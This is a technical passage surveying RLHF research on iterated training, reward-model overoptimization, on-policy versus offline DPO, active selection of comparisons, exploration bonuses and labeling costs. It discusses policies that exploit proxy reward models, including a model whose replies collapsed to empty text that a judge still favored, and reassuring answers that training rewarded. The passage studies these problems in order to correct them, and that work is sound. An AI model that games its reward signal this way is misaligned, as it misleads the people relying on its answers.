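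If the developer splits one budget of 20,000 labels between two rounds, each reward model trains on fewer labels, which should lower $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ or raise $\beta_{\text{RL}}$. In the example, two rounds over the same distance still beat one as long as $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ stays below 0.74, or below 0.62 if $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ also drops to 0.9. Nobody has measured how far the constants would move. But peak reward rose so slowly with the number of labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiments that halving a batch of this size probably lowers it only slightly, so two or three rounds are probably better than one. Ten rounds of 2,000 would be riskier, because Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat guessing with that many labels. Pooling labels across rounds reduces this risk, since the last reward model still trains on all 20,000.

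### Four simulated rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labelers. In each round, the gold model labeled responses to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulated feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. The KL penalty was tiny ($\beta = 0.0001$), so it did little to prevent overoptimization. Nearly all results are averages over eight runs.

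After the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. The outcome of later rounds depended on what the developer kept from earlier rounds.

| Choice in each round | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on all labels so far | Highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model trained on a fixed number of labels, sampled from all rounds | Lower, and slightly better than using only the latest labels |
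| Reward model trained only on the latest labels | Lower, but far better than the first round |
| Policy restarted from the base model | Least overoptimization |
| Policy started partway between its last starting point and its last result | Steady improvement, but never caught up with restarting |
| Policy continued from the last result | Overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover |

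The runs that used only the latest labels give the clearest evidence for labeling current outputs. Their fourth reward model was trained on no more labels than the first but led to a much better policy, so the source of the labels mattered as well as their number.

Most of the advantage of pooling probably came from having four times as many labels, since mixing old and new labels without increasing their number was only slightly better than using just the latest ones. A developer who throws out the old labels at each round ends up using a quarter of what they paid for. Wolf and colleagues did not include a run with 4,000 labels on the base model's outputs, which would have shown how much of the total improvement came from labeling current outputs.

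They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds instead of pooling the labels. Averaging the models' scores or parameters gave no clear gain over using the latest model. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score performed nearly as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round.

Carrying the policy forward gave the worst results. Average gold reward in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero, even though the reward models had fresh labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied after prolonged training. Starting partway back helped on average, but it did not recover the runs that had overoptimized most severely.

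This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' formula, in which each round continues from the last. But their formula divides a fixed distance into short stretches, while Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, well past the peak in gold reward. A developer who wants to continue from the current policy should stop each round before gold reward starts to fall. If the policy has already passed that point, as the developer with the reassuring answers suspects, the developer should go back to the reference policy or an earlier checkpoint. Restarting takes more compute and limits how far the final policy can improve, but without it much of the value of the fresh labels is lost.

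Improvements shrank after about three rounds. This roughly fits a $\log k$ rule, under which the second round should add as much as the third and fourth together. But it is not a real test of the rule, because the best runs restarted each round, so their distances did not accumulate.

Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. Even where average proxy and gold rewards had moved closer together, their distributions drifted apart again at high KL divergence. More rounds may not remove the problem. The known guarantee for this kind of repeated retraining holds only if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses, and Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

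Their gains may also overstate what a developer with 20,000 labels can expect, because a first reward model trained on 1,000 labels leaves a lot of room for improvement.

### New responses without new labels

Collecting labels on the model's current outputs adds both new responses and new human judgments to training. Generating the new responses takes only compute, and they help even without the new judgments.

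Song and colleagues explain why, using DPO on a fixed dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives two kinds of response, half the time each, and people like them equally. Training could cut both to 30% and give the other 40% to a third kind that nobody has labeled. The DPO loss would be unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, and both have fallen by the same amount. Song and colleagues prove that DPO guarantees nothing about the KL-penalized objective unless the labels cover every response that any policy might give.

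Reinforcement learning measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so it would detect the unlabeled 40% at once. If the learned scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$, and the labels need to cover only policies within that distance. The trained policy then falls short of the best penalized policy by at most a constant times

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

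where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average squared error on reference-policy responses and $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy within that distance raises a response's probability. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the distance is 20 nats, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ can be exponentially large even when the divergence is bounded. So the theorem gives a reason to prefer reinforcement learning to DPO when coverage is poor, but little assurance about any particular model.

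The HyPO method adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on the policy's own responses. It needs no new labels or reward model. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. It raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%.

In the best-known controlled comparison, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the same loss on either a fixed dataset (offline) or the policy's own responses (online). A preference model trained on the fixed dataset judged the policy's responses, so neither method used extra human judgments. At the same KL divergence, online training generally gave better results on all four tasks tested (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), and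 it reached a higher peak. Both methods eventually overoptimized. The offline results came from a search over many settings and the online results from one fixed setting, which if anything favored offline training.

Tang, Guo and colleagues found that neither the variety nor the quality of the offline responses convincingly explained the gap, and that larger policies did not close it. The offline policies were better at identifying the preferred response in a pair but wrote worse responses. Offline training did improve when its data resembled the starting policy's own responses.

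| Responses used in training | Who judges them | What this can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | People, before training | Faults visible in the old responses |
| Current outputs | Nobody, or a model trained on the old labels | Also drift toward responses that nobody labeled |
| Current outputs | People, during training | Also the reward model's errors on those responses |

The comparison by Tang, Guo and colleagues is therefore a reason to sample from the current policy, but it isn't evidence for or against buying labels. A developer who uses DPO on a fixed dataset should try sampling first, since it adds no labeling cost. A developer who already uses reinforcement learning has this benefit and can gain more only from new judgments.

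### Why each batch can be worth more than the last

Kim and colleagues analyze DPO with fresh labels in every round and give a theoretical reason to expect those labels to improve the policy quickly. If a batch is large enough, training moves the policy closer to the target, the optimal penalized policy for people's true preferences. A policy closer to the target produces the target's responses more often, so labels on its outputs reveal more about the differences that still matter.

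Let $r$ be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's, and let $C(r)$ measure how poorly a policy at that distance may cover the target. If $n$ is the batch size, and leaving out constants, the distance after the next round satisfies

$$r_{\text{next}}^2 \approx \frac{C(r)}{n}$$

Kim and colleagues show that $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. The results below assume this worst case, with a starting distance of 3 and batches of 1,000.

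| Labels so far | Distance with fresh labels each round | Distance with labels from the starting policy only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 0.060 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.034 | 0.37 |

Offline training would need about 360,000 labels to reach 0.034. The real numbers would be much larger because the example leaves out the constants, but the theorem describes the same pattern. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the target, offline learning in the worst case needs a number of labels proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the coverage at the starting distance. With fresh labels, the number is roughly the larger of $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$, so poor initial coverage (a large $C$) no longer multiplies the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term.

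The batches must be large enough, however. With batches of 40 labels, the distance after the first round would be 3.2, slightly larger than at the start. The smallest batch that keeps the distance from growing is $C(r)/r^2$. In the example, that is 45 labels at a distance of 3, 7 at 1, and 122 at 0.1. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers may do best with large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when they want precision.

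The theorem depends on strong assumptions: preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy has a simple form that can represent the target exactly, and the labeler reports true preferences. If the labeler is biased, the policy converges to the labeler's preferences rather than the true ones.

In this analysis, each round trains only on the newest batch. The old labels hardly matter in the theory because later ones are so much more informative. Wolf and colleagues' reward models did benefit from pooling old labels with new ones, however, and a developer who has already paid for the old labels has no reason to leave them out unless they do harm.

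Kim and colleagues' experiments fit the theory but don't test it in isolation. On Reddit summaries, five rounds of DPO with fresh labels kept improving a 1.4-billion-parameter model, while five passes over the first round's labels stopped helping early and then made the model worse. However, the model with fresh labels trained on five times as many labels. On general chat, three rounds with fresh labels raised LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%. A single round of on-policy training reached only 39.8%, so much of the benefit came from continuing to collect labels.

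### When current outputs are the wrong ones to label

For some models, other people's responses teach more than their own. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with two rounds of DPO, using either a fixed dataset of other models' responses or the model's own current outputs in each round. The same ranking model, PairRM, labeled everything, so the labeler could not account for any difference. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

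| First round, then second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed dataset, then fixed dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed dataset, then current outputs | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Current outputs, then fixed dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Current outputs, then current outputs | 44.5% | 19.1% | 5.6% |

For Llama-3, which had already had extensive preference training, current outputs worked better in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, did best with the fixed dataset first and its own outputs second, and worst with its own outputs in both rounds. Phi-2 hardly improved with any combination, and training on its current outputs made it slightly worse unless it had already done so in the first round.

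Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. Early on, a model needs more varied examples than its own outputs provide to learn what the labeler likes. Later, once it writes reasonably well, it gains more from comparing its own good responses. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a similar difference between models. Responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, improved Mistral-Base more than Mistral-Base's own responses did, while the instruction-tuned Llama-3 and Gemma-2 improved more with their own.

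The kind of task may also matter. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) argues that on-policy data helps mostly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. This is doubtful as a general rule, because Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own outputs as from the fixed dataset in the first round on AlpacaEval, which consists largely of open-ended requests. Tang, Guo and colleagues also found some of their largest gaps on summarization, though the gap on general chat was smaller.

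All of these studies measure how much average quality improves. A sensible way to improve a weak model's average quality is to start with good responses from elsewhere and move to its current outputs as it improves. The developer with the reassuring answers wants to correct a fault that training produced, and a fixed dataset from a stronger model might contain excellent answers but almost no examples of that fault. A developer who suspects overoptimization should therefore label current outputs, even if the model is weak.

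Random sampling of current outputs still uses many labels on pairs that provide little information about the fault. Of the developer's 1,000 comparisons, 490 would be between two plain answers. Random sampling also misses rare cases. If one prompt in 10,000 comes from a user who plans to stop taking a prescribed drug, a random batch of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt.

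## Choosing which comparisons to label

Active selection is meant to waste fewer labels than random sampling. The developer generates more candidate pairs than people can label, estimates how much each label would improve the reward model, and sends out only the pairs with the highest estimates. These estimates often come from an ensemble of reward models. A pessimistic developer uses the same kind of ensemble to avoid uncertain answers by lowering their scores, whereas in active selection the developer asks people about them.

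### What makes a comparison informative

Suppose a user describes a plan to open a café, and the developer has three pairs of answers it could have labeled. Four reward models predict how often people would prefer the first answer in each pair.

| Pair | Predictions of the four models | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer against one that stops mid-sentence | 93%, 95%, 95%, 97% | 0.0002 | 0.003 bits |
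| Formal answer against a casual one with the same advice | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Reassuring answer against a plain one | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

The last column measures how far a label would narrow down which of the four models is right. Write $H(p)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, which is 1 bit at 50% and zero at certainty. The expected information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

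$$I = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

If the developer starts with equal confidence in all four models and the reassuring answer wins, the combined credibility of the two models that gave it a 90% chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%. A second win raises it to 99%. A label on the careful answer rarely changes anything, because all four models already predict that it will win.

The average prediction is 50% both for the formal and casual answers and for the reassuring and plain ones. But for the formal and casual pair, each model predicts about 50% because many earlier labels have shown that people split evenly on tone, so another label would add little. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it and aleatoric if it would remain, as with real differences in taste. A rule that selects only comparisons with predictions near 50% can use the whole labeling budget on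 differences in taste.

Choosing from many responses also helps the developer find rare kinds of answers. The table compares labeling one random pair per prompt against drawing 16 responses and labeling a mixed pair (one reassuring answer and one plain one) whenever the 16 contain both.

| Share of reassuring answers | Mixed pairs per 1,000 random labels | Mixed pairs per 1,000 labels when choosing from 16 responses |
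|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 16 |
| 1% | 20 | 149 |
| 30% | 420 | 997 |

The last column is an upper limit, because the developer selects the mixed pair only if the reward models disagree about it. Models trained on the same 40 lucky comparisons might share an error and agree. The developer would then miss the mixed pair and would have done better labeling random pairs.

### Ten times fewer labels in a simulation

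The largest reported savings come from work by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in March 2026. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt, and used a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate human labelers. The simulator computed a Bradley-Terry probability for each pair and drew the winner at random using that probability, so the labels were noisy. The same simulator then measured each trained policy's win rate against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts.

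| Algorithm | Responses that the simulator compares | When training happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two random responses from the starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two random responses from the latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, from scratch on all labels so far |
| Online RLHF | A random two of 16 responses from the current policy | Every 64 labels |
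| Information-directed exploration | The two of those 16 on which the ensemble's predictions vary most | Every 64 labels |

The ensemble consists of 100 sets of small networks, called heads, on top of one reward model. Each head's prediction adds three parts: the reward model's ordinary estimate, the output of a random network that never trains, and the output of a correction network that learns from the labels. Where labels are plentiful, the correction networks learn to cancel the random ones, and the predictions agree. Elsewhere the random parts remain and the predictions spread out. All this adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. With $p_z$ as the prediction of head $z$, the algorithm sends out the pair

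$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_z\big[\,p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big]$$

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

The policy trains on the labeled pair and also on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, so the pair used to train the reward model need not be the best one for training the policy. Earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches, so the team added a small positive constant to every training signal, which prevented the collapse. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of a fixed reference policy.

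Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. This tenfold saving comes from both training on current outputs and selecting which comparisons to label. Comparing the method with online RLHF isolates the effect of selection fairly well, since online RLHF draws as many responses and updates as often. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, the win-rate curves show that periodic and online RLHF improve on offline RLHF but still fall short of information-directed exploration. Selection therefore accounts for a real part of the saving, but less than a factor of ten. Asghari and colleagues credit both changes with "enormous gains" but do not report how much each contributes.

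The abstract's 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. The team fitted each algorithm's win rate after $n$ labels with the formula

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

and projected that 1 million labels would match 1 billion offline ones. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold. The offline formula also has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used, and it assumes that win rates approach 100% without leveling off. A developer should plan around the measured saving.

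Even that saving depends on fast labeling. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels take about 310 updates. If people returned each batch in an hour, collection would take 13 days nonstop, and at a day per batch it would take ten months. A developer that receives labels weekly has to choose thousands of pairs at once, and labels for many of the highest-variance pairs may then provide the same information.

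### Random pairs as a harder baseline

A developer who already labels random pairs of current outputs may gain much less. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection against this baseline using online DPO. They trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. AI judges, from a small reward model called DeBERTa up to GPT-5, supplied the labels and measured win rates against the starting model. These are some of the results, averaged over three runs:

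| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, selected pairs | Change in benchmark accuracy, random | Change in benchmark accuracy, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
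| General instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

When a GPT-5 model was the judge, random pairs did better in all six comparisons on harmlessness and general instructions. With the other judges, neither method was consistently better.

Gemma-2B's large loss of accuracy reflects occasional collapses. In one example, all 16 of its sampled replies were empty by step 500, while its win rate under the Beaver judge had risen above 70%. The labels were fresh throughout, but the judge that supplied them favored the empty replies. Oh and colleagues suggest that selecting pairs may protect fragile models from such collapses, but the evidence is mixed. On harmlessness, average benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points in three of twelve model-judge combinations with random pairs, and in none with selected pairs. On general instructions, it fell that far in three of nine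 combinations with either method.

Selection also took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of labeling and training instead of 9. That is a serious drawback when a cheap AI judge supplies the labels, but it hardly matters when people do. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra three minutes cost about 19 cents, probably less than one human comparison.

The selection rule may explain much of the disappointing result. It first picks the prompts with the highest response entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward, which are the pairs where the policy already favors one response most strongly. DPO scales each update by the probability the policy gave to the opposite label. For a pair with no difference in implicit reward, this probability is always 0.5. For a pair with a difference of three points, it is 0.05 when the favored response wins and 0.95 when it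 loses. If the favored response wins 95% of the time, as the policy predicts, the average is 0.09, so the label changes the policy less than a fifth as much.

*CoAct* (2026) describes a similar two-stage method, which it attributes to Muldrew and colleagues, as choosing the pairs with the *lowest* certainty. Oh and colleagues' experiments are therefore good evidence against one selection rule but do not test ensemble disagreement.

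### Why DPO learns more from clear contrasts

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for choosing comparisons under the same conditions in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models, chose two responses with the help of an ensemble, and had an AI judge pick the better one. They then used the resulting datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points over the untrained starting point.

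| Pair sent to the judge | DPO model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses that are each plausibly the best (double Thompson sampling) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| A plausible best and a plausible worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
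| No judge: a large Qwen model's response always beats a tiny one's (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues found that 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better DPO model than 60,000 chosen at random. Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than random selection for DPO and about as well for the reward model. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points in DPO scores and 2 points in reward-model scores as noise.

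They explain that pairing a strong response with a much weaker one gives DPO a clearer signal than pairing two strong responses. DeltaQwen supports this: it produced the best DPO average without any judgments, though mostly because of one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. A developer who only wants a better DPO model can try such ready-made pairs before paying for labels. These pairs would not help the developer with the reassuring answers, who needs to learn what people prefer.

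The best way to choose comparisons also depended on the aim of the training in an earlier DeepMind study. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model. The best method was double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward models at random from the ensemble and compares the response each one scores highest, so the labels go toward finding the best response. Choosing the most informative comparisons worked very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because some of that information didn't help to choose good responses.

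### What selection can save in theory

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* asks how many labels a reward model needs to name the better response in every pair of a fixed pool. Each pair has a confidence interval for its difference in reward. If the whole interval lies above zero, the winner is clear even when the interval is wide. A narrow interval that contains zero still needs labels. The paper's greedy algorithm therefore labels the pair with the largest

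$$D(z) - |\hat\Delta(z)|$$

where $\hat\Delta(z)$ is the estimated difference for pair $z$ and $D(z)$ is half the width of its interval. This refines the simpler rule of asking about near-ties, because a near-tie that people have already labeled many times has a small $D$.

In an example with $d$ unrelated kinds of pair, the responses differ by 1 point in all but one kind, and by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the last. A standard design that always labels the pair with the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly across the kinds, so it needs a number of labels proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$. The greedy algorithm needs only about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. If all 100 kinds were near-ties, the greedy algorithm would not reduce the number of labels needed.

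The paper also gives a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee for any pool of pairs. The main term in its label count matches a lower bound for all possible methods, up to constants and logarithms. The constant depends on the size of the reward differences, and is about 1.2 if none exceeds 2 points and 19 if some reach 5. The theory is useful for choosing which pairs to label, but much less useful for deciding how many labels to collect. The guarantee includes a warm-up phase, and for 100 pairs with 15 features the formula requires about 5 million labels at 95% confidence, while the paper's own simulation of that size uses 75.

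The greedy algorithm also did well on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in the only one of these experiments that used human judgments. The reward model was a simple layer trained on features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with comparisons chosen 50 at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately when the greedy algorithm chose the comparisons than when random selection or any of four other rules did. It also tended to pick better responses out of eight, though some of the confidence intervals for that improvement included zero.

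Training a good policy doesn't require ranking every pair correctly. If two responses differ by 0.1 points, the better one wins 52.5% of the time, and identifying it takes about 1,500 labels. A policy that picks the wrong one loses only 0.1 points. The paper doesn't establish how a better reward model affects the trained language model.

### Exploration bonuses

Choosing which comparisons to label cannot help if the policy never generates the responses that people should judge. An exploration bonus addresses this by rewarding the policy during training for responses of uncertain quality, so that it generates them more often and people can label them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) identifies the main difficulty as finding the pairs whose uncertainty matters most for improving the policy.

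Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the bonus from past comparisons:

$$b(x,y,y') = \gamma\,\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^{\top}$$

Here $\psi$ is the difference between the two responses' features, and $V$ grows in the directions that earlier comparisons have covered. The bonus has the same form as the margin that Zhu and colleagues subtract for pessimism, except that training adds it. With one feature and $\lambda = 1$, the bonus is $\gamma$ before any comparisons are labeled, $0.16\gamma$ after 40 comparisons and $0.03\gamma$ after 1,000.

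The gains were modest. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 36.1% with no bonus, 38.2% and 40.1% with two earlier kinds of bonus, and 41.6% with the new one. On new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, the new bonus raised the win rate from 72.5% to 74.1%. Doubling the bonus's weight lowered it to 72.4%, so a developer who sets the bonus too high can lose the whole benefit.

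Exploration bonuses may matter more when some responses are far better than others. When one response beats another 99% of the time, nearly every label is the same and gives little information about how much better that response is. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* points out that the number of labels earlier online methods required could grow exponentially with the range of rewards. A range of 5 points gives a factor of about 150, and a range of 10 gives about 22,000. The paper introduces a bonus method that needs a number of labels that grows only polynomially with the range.

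An exploration bonus trains a policy to write answers of unknown quality, so the developer should use that policy only to collect labels and train the release version without the bonus.

### When selection is worth paying for

The studies disagree partly because "active selection" covers rules that would choose different pairs. Applied to the café example, they would choose as follows:

| Rule | Pair it would choose |
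|---|---|
| Prediction closest to 50% | Either formal against casual or reassuring against plain |
| Greatest variance (Asghari and colleagues) | Reassuring against plain |
| Interval that most clearly contains zero (*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*) | Reassuring against plain |
| Largest difference in implicit reward (Oh and colleagues) | Careful against unfinished |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (Melikidze and colleagues) | Careful against unfinished |

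The last two rules choose the same pair but led to opposite results. This is probably because Melikidze and colleagues measured the difference with a separate reward model, on responses that mostly came from other language models. DPO had not yet trained the policy to distinguish those responses, so it could still learn a lot from a clear contrast. Oh and colleagues measured the difference with the policy's own implicit reward, which is large only after the policy has learned the contrast.

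A developer who trains a separate reward model has more reason to select pairs by uncertainty than one who uses DPO. With DPO, the same labeled pair has to provide both new information and a clear contrast. The DeepMind algorithm trains a separate reward model, so people can label the most uncertain pair, and the policy can then be trained on the responses with the highest and lowest scores.

The results also disagree partly because their baselines differ. The tenfold saving is relative to offline labels, while the null result is relative to labels on randomly chosen on-policy comparisons. Model size probably explains little. Oh and colleagues suspect that selection helps less when the pretrained model is strong, but the DeepMind team found large gains with a 9-billion-parameter model, which is bigger than any that Oh and colleagues used. None of these experiments trained a model near the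 current frontier.

Selection is most promising when labels are expensive compared with computing, for example when doctors supply them, and when labeled batches come back quickly enough for the developer to retrain the ensemble many times. Before relying on selection, the developer should use a random sample of comparisons to check that the ensemble's errors are larger where its predictions vary more. If they aren't, the extra computing has no benefit.

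For rare and dangerous cases, the developer also has to select prompts. The DeepMind algorithm takes prompts in random order and selects only which responses to compare, so it would miss a one-in-10,000 question about stopping a prescribed drug as often as random sampling does. Scoring pairs for 100,000 prompts would include about ten such questions, but the ensemble would flag them only if its members' scores differed. If all the members give reassuring answers high scores, a person has to search for these prompts by topic and send them for labeling regardless of the variance.

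The developer should also choose some comparisons at random. The rest are selected to be unusually hard or easy, so the reward model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary output, and they cannot serve as an audit batch.

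## What preference labels cost and how developers buy them

Developers pay for much more than the time people spend choosing the better answer. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) itemizes the cost of a simpler task, in which people labeled TikTok comments for hate speech. Labelers earned £9 an hour. Their pay came to £18 for a test, £54 for a pilot and £162 for the main work, and the platform's fee added £78. The main work accounted for only about half of the £312 total.

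Discarded work also raises the price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" was singular or plural, at a nominal $41 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only some people's answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93, compared with $69 from carefully recruited students. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that the labeling company Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills required and regional living costs.

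A rough formula combines these parts:

$$\text{cost per usable comparison} = \frac{k\,t\,w\,(1+m)}{u} + \frac{F}{N}$$

Here $k$ people each spend $t$ hours on a comparison at an hourly wage $w$, and the vendor or platform adds a margin $m$. A share $u$ of the comparisons passes quality control. $F$ is the fixed cost of writing instructions and recruiting and testing labelers, which the developer spreads over $N$ usable comparisons. In the examples above, $m$ was one third for the TikTok comments and $u$ was about 0.44 for the crowdworkers. The formula leaves out the cost of delay.

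### Published prices

A widely repeated price for a human comparison, $0.67, is an estimate. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) took Google Cloud's price for text classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, and applied it to the 304 words in an average Reddit post and two summaries. The estimate leaves out labeler training and any premium for expertise. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) later described the $0.67 as money spent. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) relies on it for a range of $0.50 to $1.00. Neither newer paper independently confirms the price.

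Other figures come from *HRLAIF* (2024), which compared human and AI labeling; *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large labeling effort for reward models; and *JudgmentBench* (2026), in which 51 lawyers judged legal work.

| Source | Work | Price |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | Comparing two short summaries | $0.67 (estimate) |
| *HRLAIF*, 2024 | Comparing two answers, with three labelers | ¥6.3, or a little under $1 |
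| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025 | Comparing two answers | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| Lambert, 2026 | Human preference data in general | $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt |
| *JudgmentBench*, 2026 | Expert legal judgments | About $16 |

The legal figure is $48,500 divided by 3,069 judgments, about half of which were rubric scores rather than comparisons. The $48,500 is the estimated value of the lawyers' time, at $125 or $1,000 an hour, so it is not a market price either.

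The prices reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* are low partly because its labelers prioritized pairs with a clear right answer, used AI tools to check facts and skipped pairs they could not decide. Some of the paper's authors also labeled without pay. A developer who wants to know whether users like reassurance cannot skip the ambiguous pairs, so Lambert's figure of $1 or more is a safer assumption.

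### Longer answers and expert labelers

Labels get more expensive as conversations grow, because labelers have more to read. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which conversations average 2,638 characters and each of the two responses averages 1,695. That is about 1,000 words per comparison, more than three times as many as in the Reddit example. At Google's 2023 rate, one person's judgment would cost about $2.20. NVIDIA required three to five people per comparison, so each comparison would cost about $6.60 to $11.

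Hiring expert labelers multiplies the cost again. The next table uses invented but plausible inputs: one labeler per comparison, a margin of one third, 80% usable work and $5,000 in fixed costs.

| Task | Time and pay | Cost per usable comparison, before fixed costs | Total for 1,000 | Total for 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 2 minutes at $20 an hour | $1.11 | $6,100 | $27,000 |
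| Medical advice, judged by a doctor | 10 minutes at $150 an hour | $42 | $47,000 | $838,000 |
| An AI agent's software project | 1 hour at $100 an hour | $167 | $172,000 | $3.3 million |

For a small batch of chat comparisons, most of the money goes on setup. For expert work, setup hardly matters.

The software reviewer works for an hour but supplies at most one bit of information, the same as someone who compares two short answers. Developers of agents therefore have a strong reason to ask for more than a single choice. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert mentions marking specific passages as good or bad and writing critiques. Both give more information but are harder to collect, and developers rarely use them extensively.

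### Buying from a labeling company

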